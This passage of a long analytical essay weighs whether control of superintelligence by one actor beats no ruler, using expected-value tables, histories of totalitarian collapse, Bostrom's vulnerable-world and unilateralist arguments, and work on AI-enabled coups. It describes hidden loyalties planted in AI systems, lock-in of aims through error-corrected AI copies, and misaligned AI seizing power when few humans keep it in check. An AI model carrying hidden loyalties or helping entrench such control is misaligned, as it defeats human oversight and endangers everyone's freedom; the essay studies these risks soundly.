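Herd also expects the ruler to improve with time. He argues that people's characters change with their circumstances more than we tend to think, and this ruler would have centuries to change. An honest AI could tell the ruler whether critics were right. The ruler could order it to flatter instead, but would remember giving the order, which would make self-deception harder than usual. Herd thinks most people who reflected in such conditions would end up wanting everyone to be free and happy, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects.

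Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance that one of the people most likely to gain control is truly horrible, with horrible results, at 1–10%. He says these are guesses. He knows of almost no other close analysis of the question, and he would prefer not to build superintelligence until people understand it better. He prefers a single ruler only to one alternative, giving many people AI systems that could each be used to take over the world, which he thinks would be unstable. He would rather have a small group in charge than one person, because averaging the group's wishes would dilute those of any horrible person among them.

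Herd's account of past cruelty fits some atrocities much better than others. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* ranks the ten worst episodes of deliberate mass killing since 1800 and judges fanaticism a major cause of eight. The exceptions are the First World War, caused mainly by competition between states, and the killing in Leopold's Congo, caused mainly by greed. So one of Herd's leading examples is unusual among the worst cases. The classification involves many debatable judgements, and the essay leaves out accidental famines, which killed enormous numbers and support Herd's point about ignorance. But a superintelligence would correct ignorance about grain yields more easily than the belief that a whole class or race deserves to die.

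### A ruler who needs nobody

Herd worked out his argument in a debate with a LessWrong writer called cousin_it. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, revising them to answer each other's points, and published the results when neither had persuaded the other.

cousin_it draws a different lesson from Leopold, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. The same man ruled both, so his character can't explain the difference, but his power over the Congolese was far greater. cousin_it thinks subjects have generally suffered more when their rulers were more absolute and less accountable. An AI-assisted ruler would have a greater advantage over everyone else than Leopold had.

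Leopold had more power in the Congo and also more to gain there from cruelty. Either could explain what he did, so the example can't settle the dispute.

cousin_it adds that we should not be reassured if the ruler does not need our labour, because the early United States did not need Native Americans and they fared badly. Herd would answer that the settlers wanted Native Americans' land, whereas a ruler with the resources of whole galaxies could leave the Earth alone. But cousin_it doubts that a ruler rich enough to keep favourite creatures would choose imperfect humans, when the ruler could create new creatures or keep a few of us and discard the rest.

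Even a ruler who wanted to help might do so according to an ideology or a religion, and cousin_it gives the examples of forcing gay people into conversion therapy and trying to create a New Soviet Man. He doesn't expect a wise AI to prevent this, because rulers have always wanted yes-men, and he points out that the US government recently demanded that Anthropic's AI not restrict the government. A ruler who chose an AI that agreed with everything could drift into a private world where other people gradually seemed less real.

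I think the two writers agree on more than they realise.

Herd observes that rulers have treated their subjects well or badly depending on how much they needed the subjects' loyalty. A ruler with a superintelligence would no longer need that loyalty, which would remove a common motive for cruelty as well as a common reason for restraint. The subjects' treatment would then depend on what the ruler wanted and whether those wishes improved.

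### Would a comfortable ruler improve?

One reader of the debate objected that comfort breeds complacency. People often make moral progress because something has gone wrong in their lives, but this ruler could remove any discomfort by asking. The reader imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for, never faces difficulty and matures only if they ask to. That child would be unlikely to become a wise adult, and it isn't clear why an adult ruler in the same position would do much better.

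Herd relies on the ruler having plenty of time, but time may not help. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that the ruler asks the AI for help in becoming a better person, and a 3% chance of some other request that permanently ends the search, such as to feel content forever. Whichever request comes first decides the outcome. The chance that the request for moral improvement comes first is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, and living for more centuries does not raise it.

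The same reader argued that the ruler's views would depend on the AI. An AI that favoured consistency might point out the ruler's contradictions and lead the ruler towards the philosophy that Herd expects. Another might correctly tell the ruler that Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology would be more fulfilling. If so, whoever trained the AI would strongly influence what the ruler came to believe, and the ruler's own good character would matter less.

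Herd replied that he doesn't expect anyone to change their values. The ruler only has to care about other people's welfare slightly more than they want those people to suffer, and tell the AI to make life better for everyone. This argument is simpler and probably better, but by making it Herd gives up much of the claim that power purifies. If the ruler's values don't have to improve, the outcome depends almost entirely on who wins. Herd thinks that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but he accepts that malevolent people are over-represented in positions of power.

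Another reader complained that Herd was making excuses for tyrants. The reader argued that people who torture for profit are not good people in bad circumstances, because a good person wouldn't torture even for profit. Herd answered that this misses his point, since a ruler with a superintelligence would have no profit to make from torture. He was trying to predict what tyrants would do once cruelty was no longer useful, not to excuse them.

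Both have a point. Someone who ruins thousands of lives for a little more rubber evidently gives those lives very little weight. Herd is right that a little weight is enough when the ruler gives up nothing by being kind, but it isn't enough when kindness conflicts with something else the ruler wants. A third reader pointed out that many people who are already safe and well off still worry about what others think of them, and that a dictator might reshape a whole culture to be admired. Herd thought the easiest way to win admiration would be to give people what they want. He added that the ruler could also have the AI make everyone think highly of the ruler, and that this need not be very harmful in itself, though many people would regard it as a catastrophe.

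Reflection is least likely to help the people who most need it. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* points out that sadists may enjoy suffering for its own sake, and that fanatics may believe it is morally good to inflict it on wrongdoers. Neither attitude has to rest on a mistake that an honest adviser could correct. Fanatics also tend to regard doubt as a sin, so they might forbid the AI from raising doubts.

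### How bad the worst ruler could be

Herd's figures look very favourable to a single ruler. If we use his 90–99% for *p* and keep the earlier values of 100 for a good ruler and 60 for no ruler, whether a single ruler is better than none depends on the value we give a bad ruler.

| Value of a bad ruler (*B*) | Break-even probability | Expected value if *p* = 90% | Expected value if *p* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
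| −100 | 0.80 | 80 | 98 |
| −300 | 0.90 | 60 | 96 |
| −1,000 | 0.964 | −10 | 89 |
| −3,900 | 0.99 | −300 | 60 |
| −10,000 | 0.996 | −910 | −1 |

If a bad ruler is worth −100, one-actor control is better than no ruler throughout Herd's range. At −10,000 it is worse throughout the range, because the break-even probability of a good ruler is (60 + 10,000)/(100 + 10,000), or about 0.996. Between −300 and −3,900, the answer depends on which end of the range we believe. Someone could therefore accept all of Herd's claims about psychology and still reject his conclusion.

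A value of −10,000 means that the worst ruler is a hundred times as bad as a good ruler is good. A ruler could be that bad because a superintelligence might keep victims alive, whereas an ordinary tyrant's victims eventually die. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people that asked about eternal punishment. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people for ever, chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey the figure was 19–25%. Few of these people would build a hell if they had the chance, but some are not sadists in any ordinary sense, so an estimate that counts only sadists and psychopaths could miss them.

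Herd could fairly object to the value of 60 for a world with no ruler, since he expects such a world to go badly. But lowering it doesn't help him much. Even if having no ruler meant certain extinction, with a value of 0, the break-even probability at −10,000 would still be 10,000/10,100, or just over 99%.

His better reply is that the worst ruler might also emerge from a world that starts with no one in control. Suppose the chance of this is 2% and such a world is otherwise worth 60. Its expected value is then 0.98 × 60 − 0.02 × 10,000, or about −141. One-actor control has a higher expected value if its own chance of producing the worst ruler is below about 2.4%, which is within Herd's range of 1–10%. Because the worst case is so bad, the values of 100 and 60 hardly matter, and the better choice depends almost entirely on which path is less likely to put such a person in power.

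## Whether a bad ruler's control could become permanent

Assigning huge losses to the worst rulers makes sense only if their rule lasts, because a tyranny that cannot end determines the whole future. If a tyranny collapses after thirty years, it is still a catastrophe for everyone who lived under it, but their grandchildren can recover.

The philosopher Toby Ord draws the line slightly differently in passages quoted in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice about global problems. He considers an oppressive order an existential catastrophe if it cuts off almost all of humanity's potential, even if people could in principle escape from it. A regime that lasted three centuries and left its survivors close to collapse would qualify. If the regime left all of humanity's potential intact, Ord would call it a dark age.

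The break-even probability depends heavily on how likely a bad ruler's control is to become permanent. Suppose that, on the scale where a good ruler is worth 100 and no ruler is worth 60, a bad ruler who eventually falls leaves a world worth 40 and a permanent tyranny is worth −1,000. If the chance of permanence is 5%, the expected value of a bad ruler is 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −12, and the break-even probability is 72/112, or about 0.64.

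| Value of a permanent tyranny | Break-even if 5% of bad rulers become permanent | If 25% do | If all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| −1,000 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| −10,000 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.996 |

Someone who thinks a bad ruler's control is unlikely to become permanent can therefore accept a much higher chance that the ruler turns out to be bad, unless permanent tyranny would be so terrible that even a small chance of it outweighs everything else. The table slightly overstates the case for accepting a ruler, because good rulers could also lose power if bad ones can.

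### Why totalitarian states ended

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks how long such a tyranny could last. He says totalitarian states try to remake human nature, and they need terror on a massive scale because people don't want to be remade. The main ones did not last long, and Caplan asks whether this was inherent in the system or just luck.

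Only military defeat ended Nazi rule. Caplan thinks Hitler could have remained dictator for life with a less aggressive foreign policy, since his generals favoured one and he had no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their countries changed because of who succeeded them. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to relatively normal lives.

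Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, so these systems' failures don't by themselves explain why they changed. Reform began when conditions were comparatively good. The new leaders could have carried on, but they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Many had lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to have seen this for themselves.

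A totalitarian state can shut out the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, and this may keep its future leaders loyal for a few generations. But it then learns little from other countries and falls behind, until they can overthrow it at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no freer neighbours to envy or fear. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*, would escape it for the same reason. Caplan concludes that the main dangers are world government and any technology that solves the problem of succession.

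He puts the chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years, and then last a thousand years or more, at 5%. He also gives estimates for particular circumstances:

| Circumstance | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| Everything he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
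| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

On these figures, lasting tyranny is 250 times as likely under a single world government as it is if the number of countries doesn't fall. They also imply that Caplan gives a single world government at most a 20% chance of arising, since a higher chance would push the overall chance of lasting tyranny above 5%.

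The 0.1% estimate is less reliable than it seems. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom suggested that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI might use it to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought modern communications would prevent any country from keeping a monopoly long enough to do this. If he was wrong, one government could control everything important even if all countries remained formally separate.

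The 25% could instead be too high. Caplan expects any world government to begin as a democracy, which might then decay. When he previewed the chapter on the blog Econlib (2005), a reader replied that a would-be despot in a global democracy would have no foreign enemy to justify extraordinary powers. Orwell similarly argued that hostile totalitarian states help sustain one another. World government would remove the enemies that help a tyrant justify his rule, as well as the freer neighbours that discredit it.

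The evidence is also thin. Caplan admits that the collapses of the Soviet bloc regimes were so interconnected that they basically count as one observation. He also wrote on Econlib that readers whom the chapter made afraid for their own future were taking him too seriously. This is consistent with the 5% risk, which is spread over many generations.

### Soldiers who refuse and workers who strike

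Caplan worried that brain scans, genetic engineering and longer lives could remove limits on rulers. AI could remove the same limits, and some that he took for granted.

Every ruler so far has relied on people who could refuse. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that anyone who wants to launch a coup or invade a country needs many others to cooperate, which limits how outrageous the project can be. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all of them cooperate is about 1 in 23,000. If the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%.

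Human soldiers don't decide independently, because fear spreads and they follow each other's example, and tyrants have usually found enough who would obey. Copies of an AI model are even less independent, so they would probably all refuse an order to fire on a crowd or all obey it. AI soldiers could therefore be a better safeguard than human ones or no safeguard at all, depending on how their makers trained them.

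In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways a small group might use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that a government buys and trusts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI for designing weapons, hacking and planning, and so outmatch everyone else.

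A hidden loyalty would be hard to remove if AI systems passed it on to the successors they helped build. The LessWrong post *Here Are The Pathways* recommends audits for such loyalties, but describes the whole threat as newly formulated, with little empirical research on it. Hadshar told Qureshi that audits could backfire. A well-meaning company might want a secret way to switch off its systems if a government used them to seize power, and an audit would take that option away.

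A plotter also has to trust the AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to seize power, because few people would be left to keep the AI in check. This makes a lasting human tyranny less likely, but only because it makes an AI takeover more likely.

Workers have also been a check on rulers. A ruler can jail people but can't confiscate their ability to work, so they can bargain or strike. Hadshar expects workers to lose this bargaining power once AI does nearly everything of economic value. Governments that lived on revenue from AI could then neglect their citizens, as some oil-rich autocracies do. In a democracy, people might still vote but have little influence. Hadshar imagines biased AI systems helping parties to pick candidates, who compete over handouts while a few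 oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

Caplan's history suggests that this loss of bargaining power matters more for how a tyranny begins than for how long it lasts. The millions who starved under Stalin and Mao worked for the state, but their labour did not enable them to bring down either ruler. People still in a democracy have much more bargaining power to lose.

### Death, doubt and plots

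Rulers' deaths did more than any uprising to end the worst of communist rule, but a future dictatorship could prevent a ruler's death from weakening it in two ways. One is to keep the ruler alive. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had been able to keep them in peak condition. The other is to make the ruler's death unimportant. 80,000 Hours describes a dictator who gives an AI full control of the army, surveillance and computer networks, with instructions to pursue the same goals forever. There would then be no successor who could relax the regime, as Khrushchev did after Stalin died.

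Caplan doubts that using AI to watch ordinary people more closely would make a tyranny last longer. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet Union in fear. The real threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party, whom a camera in every flat would not have exposed. Technology that detected private doubt would be much more dangerous. Reliable lie detection might be enough, since a regime could use it to test everyone it considered for promotion. If the Soviet leadership had been able to do this in 1985, it might have passed over Gorbachev.

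AI could also correct a weakness that has hurt past tyrants. People in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news because it sounds like disloyalty, but an honest AI adviser would report it anyway. The ruler would still have to want honesty, however. Stalin was given overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and he ignored it.

Foreign rivals are the remaining threat. A ruler whose AI gave a decisive strategic advantage could defeat them, or merely threaten to. Hadshar also suggested that several powers might make a lasting bargain instead. If AI systems could enforce agreements permanently, a few tyrants might divide up the world's resources, and eventually those of space, without fearing that the others would cheat. Nobody would be in overall control, but most people would be no freer than under one tyrant. She isn't sure that such agreements will be technically possible.

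### Whether aims can survive for a million years

Removing the old limits might extend a tyranny from decades to centuries, but lock-in requires much more. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could produce societies that stay the same for billions of years. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he named that claim as a weak point of his case, called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy", and could cite only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

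Riedel later wrote a full report, *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman. They argue that an institution run by AI systems could keep the same aims for millions of years, perhaps much longer, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

Their argument begins with the fact that computers can copy information exactly. Human institutions drift because each generation learns the institution's aims slightly differently. An AI institution could store its aims in many places, compare the copies and restore any that had changed. Suppose each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a particular error each year, and the system always restores the majority version. The error survives only if at least two copies have it, which has a chance of about 3 in a trillion a year. With five copies, at least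 three must have the error, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000 trillion.

People can preserve a text's exact words and still disagree about what they mean, as they do with old constitutions. The three researchers suggest that the institution could also preserve the interpreters. It could store AI systems that understood the original aims, or even detailed simulations of the founders' minds. It could then consult fresh copies whenever something new came up, so that no copy ran long enough for its interpretation to drift.

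All of this assumes that people learn to build AI systems that reliably pursue the aims they are given. Without such systems, no tyrant can count on an AI to carry out a plan for a million years. The techniques for building them would work for a tyrant as well as for anyone else, so progress in aligning AI with its operators makes accidents less likely and permanent tyranny easier.

Independent errors are also easier to correct than errors that affect every copy at once. A flaw in the software that compares the copies could cause the second kind, as could an intruder able to rewrite them. The ruler would first have to decide what to preserve. Fixing every detail would make any mistakes permanent, but allowing revisions could let the aims drift. The ruler could try to fix only the ultimate aims and leave the methods open, but people often discover what they care about only when they see what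 their aims lead to.

A ruling group might also split before it made its control permanent. Its members would have to agree on what the AI should do after they were gone, and each would have reason to fear that the others were adding secret instructions. If different members had their own AI systems, those systems could continue the rivalry. A single ruler avoids this problem, but the regime then depends on that person's health until the AI is ready to take over.

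### How many unlikely steps?

80,000 Hours considers stable totalitarianism possible but far from the most likely future, because it requires several unlikely things: a totalitarian regime must exist, come to dominate much of the world, and then entrench itself. An early version of its article put the chance at about 1 in 30,000. It multiplied a 10% chance that AI gives someone a decisive edge by a 3% chance that a totalitarian state gets that edge and a 1% chance that the state can use it to rule for ever.

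Althaus, whose work on malevolent leaders assumes that they are a serious danger, thought this much too low. He said he might disagree with the claim that other countries would have a strong incentive to resist. The organisation later raised its estimate for the last step to 5% and put the total below 1%, but stressed that these estimates were very uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) puts it at much less than 1%, partly because others could use AI for good. By 2026, 80,000 Hours listed the broader issue of extreme power concentration among its core problems.

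Low totals like these can mislead anyone deciding whether to accept a single ruler. They are low partly because domination is unlikely, but in a world with one actor in control, it has already happened. The relevant risk is then the chance that the ruler is bad, multiplied by the chance that a bad ruler can entrench their power. Even the 5% for the last step may be too low here, because it reflects an expectation that the rest of the world would resist, and a dominant actor could overrule it.

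For a bad ruler's control to become permanent, AI would have to make the regime far more durable than past ones. If totalitarian states lasted 75 years on average, which is a generous assumption because only a few have lasted that long, their risk of falling would be about 1.3% a year. At that rate, a state's chance of lasting a thousand years would be less than 1 in 500,000. An even chance of lasting that long would require cutting the annual risk to about 0.07%, roughly a twentieth of the historical rate. An even chance of lasting a million years would require cutting the historical rate by a factor of about 20,000.

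However, an average is the wrong thing to look at. If there is a 5% chance that AI can cut a regime's annual risk of falling almost to zero, then the chance that the regime lasts a million years is also about 5%, however quickly ordinary tyrannies fall. Past regimes are weak evidence about that 5%, because none of them had comparable technology. But technology can help a regime's opponents too. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise, and AI might help dissidents in similar ways, provided that the regime didn't control all the computers.

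### Keeping the choice open

If a bad ruler's control might be permanent, that is a further reason to delay having any ruler. People who wait can still choose a ruler later, but they may be unable to regain their freedom once they have one. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value.

Suppose a good ruler is worth 100, a bad one would be permanent and worth −100, and never having a ruler is worth 60. If a proposed ruler has an 80% chance of being good, accepting the ruler now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, the same as never having one. If people could wait and find out for certain what the ruler was like, they would accept a good one and turn down a bad one, so waiting would be worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92.

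The extra 32 comes entirely from what people learn about the ruler by waiting a generation. They might well learn, for example, whether a government kept its promises when it had a modest lead, or whether researchers had found a reliable way to detect hidden loyalties. But a clever and malevolent candidate would behave well until the decision was made, so people could never learn everything.

The calculation also assumes that the world survives the wait. Extinction is as permanent as the most durable tyranny, and it would leave no one to choose either option. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, that accepting the ruler now would prevent it, and that the chance of surviving the wait is *s*. Waiting is then worth 92*s*, which is more than the 60 from accepting now only if *s* is above about 65%.

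The choice may also not stay open. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone seizes power during the wait, and that this person is as likely to be bad as good, so the outcome is worth 0 on average. Waiting is then worth only 0.7 × 92*s*, or about 64*s*, and the world would need a 93% chance of surviving for waiting to be worthwhile. Option value is a reason to prefer disorder only if people can survive it and are still free to choose at the end.

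Caplan accepts that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he thinks people have often exaggerated how intolerable their problems were, and he fears that overblown warnings of doom could be used to justify a world government that turned out worse than the danger. His advice to distrust drastic remedies works best for slow problems such as poverty, where a country that does nothing can see how others fare and change its policy. It works less well for extinction, because no one would be left to learn from the mistake.

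A ruler's control would be easier to undo if it had a fixed term and AI systems would refuse to obey the ruler after the term expired. People would then have some chance of choosing freedom later, but only if the ruler couldn't retrain the systems in the meantime. If the ruler could, people would get their freedom back only if the ruler chose to return it.

There may also be little time to use the option. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could squeeze a century of technological progress into a decade while people still thought and negotiated at the usual speed. If the last century had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have been over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that having to decide within a day would have led to a much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse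 therefore want safeguards in place beforehand, such as spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across several democracies and ensuring that many parties keep access to the most advanced AI.

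## Races, misuse and accidents when no one can stop them

Keeping the choice of a ruler open is worth something only if the world survives without one. People who want a competent controller of AI doubt that it will. They argue that if nobody can make anyone else stop, there is no reliable defence against a malicious individual, an honest mistake or a race that every participant regrets. Their argument requires the controller only to prevent a few disasters that nobody else can, not to be wise about everything.

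### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom credits this to luck rather than care, and notes that people can't uninvent a technology.

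People have been lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the chain reaction in 1933, could have begged his colleagues not to publish, but he would have had to tell them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the banned physicists would have guessed the reason, and eventually someone would have boasted about it or published it. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, states might have confiscated glass and batteries after a few cities were destroyed, and executed people for keeping them.

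Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, so many act out of self-interest and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

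He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Bombs made of glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by doing something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Global governance |
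| 2b | Many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real thing | Global governance, sometimes with stricter policing |
| 0 | Nobody sees the danger, so even a united world goes ahead | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution by whoever goes first |

AI could cause more than one type of trouble, but Bostrom's own example is a race to build superintelligence, which he places under type 2a. In such a race, the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing the lead to someone who takes greater risks.

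Having a competent actor in control may not prevent Type 0 accidents. In 1954, the US government was competent and had full control of a hydrogen bomb test, but its scientists miscalculated the yield. They expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

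Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Stopping all technological progress would mean ending invention almost everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would be a catastrophe. He does favour delaying the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. Suppose we don't know whether devastating civilisation would take one destructive person or 100,000, and we treat each of the five powers of ten in that range as equally likely. Halving the number of such people lowers it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, so it would prevent devastation in about 0.3/5, or 6%, of the possible cases. This fits Bostrom's own guess of 5–10%.

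That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would cause mass destruction if they could, whatever the penalty. The police would have to catch them before they acted. Perfect policing within each country would still leave states free to race or attack one another, and one state that refused to police its citizens could endanger everyone else.

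### What the remedy could do in the wrong hands

To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. Officers check anything suspicious and can send a drone or the police. If this cost about $140 per person per year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of world income.

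The obvious objection is that this system would be ideal for a tyrant. Bostrom concedes that stronger social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. Even building the system and leaving it switched off would create a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

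In a footnote, Bostrom imagines rulers who kill a large part of their own population because AI police have removed the fear of revolt and robots have replaced the workers. He counts this as a special case of type 2a, so a government strong enough to close some vulnerabilities could itself be a vulnerability. He adds that the same technology would often weaken a ruler's motives for killing, much as Herd argues.

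Bostrom therefore claims only a "pro tanto" reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

The break-even probability falls as the world becomes more likely to be vulnerable. Suppose that a world with no ruler is worth 60 if it is not vulnerable and 0 if it is, and that any ruler would remove the vulnerability. If *v* is the chance that the world is vulnerable, having no ruler is worth 60(1 − *v*) on average. With good and bad rulers worth 100 and −100, the break-even probability is (160 − 60*v*)/200, or 0.8 − 0.3*v*. This is 0.8 if the world is certainly not vulnerable, 0.65 if *v* is 0.5, and 0.5 if the world is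 certainly vulnerable. On these values, even certainty that the world is vulnerable would not justify accepting a ruler who was more likely to be bad than good.

Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears to build a surveillance system. Such a system takes years to build, whereas a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. Agreement also comes slowly, even when everyone sees the danger. Both superpowers feared nuclear war for decades, yet they spent more than ten trillion dollars on the means to fight it and achieved only limited disarmament. He also suggests that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might forestall a more brutal one begun in a panic. Its designers could require permission from several independent parties before anyone used it.

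Safeguards of this kind may not settle the matter. *Singleton*, a LessWrong post on world government, points out that one design can be better than another without being good enough. Suppose permanent tyranny is as bad as devastation, and a world government would cut the chance of devastation by 10 percentage points. If safeguards reduce the chance of tyranny from 15% to 8%, world government becomes the better choice. If they reduce it from 30% to 20%, the risk of tyranny still outweighs the benefit.

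One reader of that post doubted that a world government would deliver the benefits, because wars between states would become wars between factions of one state, and people who rebel against their present governments would rebel against a global one. This objection is strong against a government pieced together from today's states. It is weaker against a dominant actor whose AI systems could crush any faction, but people have most reason to fear that kind of government.

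Bostrom's argument supports narrower powers than a ruler usually has. They would cover only acts that almost everybody condemns and disputes that would be devastating if left unresolved, so an authority holding them could leave taxes, religion and most laws alone. But he accepts that one superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would also meet the requirement, and nothing in the argument would keep that superpower within those limits.

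### One mistaken actor is enough

An uncoordinated world can do something disastrous even if nobody is malicious. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any one of whom could take a step that affects the others. If each acts on their own judgement, the group will take the step more often than it should, because the person who most overrates it decides for everyone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner is likely to have overestimated the item's value.

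Suppose releasing an AI model would be harmful, with a value of −1, and each developer's estimate of that value is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly think the release beneficial about 16% of the time. If five developers each made an independent estimate, at least one would make this mistake about 58% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies whatever the actors' motives are. If each of *n* actors independently takes a dangerous step with probability *e*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is 1%, that chance is about 5% for five actors and 63% for a hundred.

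Real actors don't decide independently. If they all had the same evidence and reasoned in the same way, they would all take the step or all refrain, and the chance that anyone took it would stay at 1% however many there were. AI developers hire from one another and read the same papers, so their decisions are somewhere between independent and identical. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a shared alarm, such as a rumour that a rival is about to win, and each actor has a 10% chance of taking the step during the alarm and no chance otherwise. Each actor's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that someone acts is about 4% with five actors and 10% with a hundred. It can't exceed 10%, because that is the chance of the alarm. But if the alarm does come, about ten of the hundred actors will take the step at once.

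A sole controller would reduce *n* to one but would still face the decision repeatedly. If the controller has a 1% chance of taking such a step each year, the chance that it does so at least once in a century is also 63%. Giving the decision to one actor has a lasting benefit only if that actor is more careful than the others or learns from close calls.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the published version of the argument, proposes an alternative to a ruler, a norm that discourages people from acting alone. If five independent actors, each with a 1% chance of error, agreed to act only when a majority approved, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 1 in 100,000. But in an uncoordinated world, an actor who is sure of being right can ignore the vote.

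That actor might be right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act without society's consent usually do more good than harm, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to everything. The historical record is less reassuring about irreversible steps, because a civilisation that had taken a fatal one would not have survived to record it.

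A controller able to stop people from releasing dangerous information could also stop people whose disclosures check unaccountable power, and the same person may seem to be doing both. In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* published details of how the hydrogen bomb worked, despite a legal challenge from the government. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that letting a few official experts put subjects off limits helped the nuclear establishment go unchallenged. People worried about unaccountable power could see him as a check on it, while those worried about proliferation could see him as a unilateralist undermining everyone else's restraint.

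Some dangerous leaks would be easier to survive than the leak of a bomb design. Suppose researchers use AI to find a serious flaw in a program that most websites run. They warn its developers, but someone leaks word of the flaw before the repair is ready, and attackers start looking for it with their own AI.

We should expect such a leak under the unilateralist's curse, because only one person has to talk. But website owners could protect themselves without a world ruler's orders if they restricted access to their sites and installed the repair quickly, as in Naam's resilient world of many capable defenders. A black ball such as a new virus would be much harder to survive this way, because nobody can protect eight billion people within hours, which is how quickly website owners can install a patch. Even a successful attack on many websites would probably fall far short of what Bostrom means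 by devastation.

### How teams trade safety for speed

Competition can wear down everyone's caution for years. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum of *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

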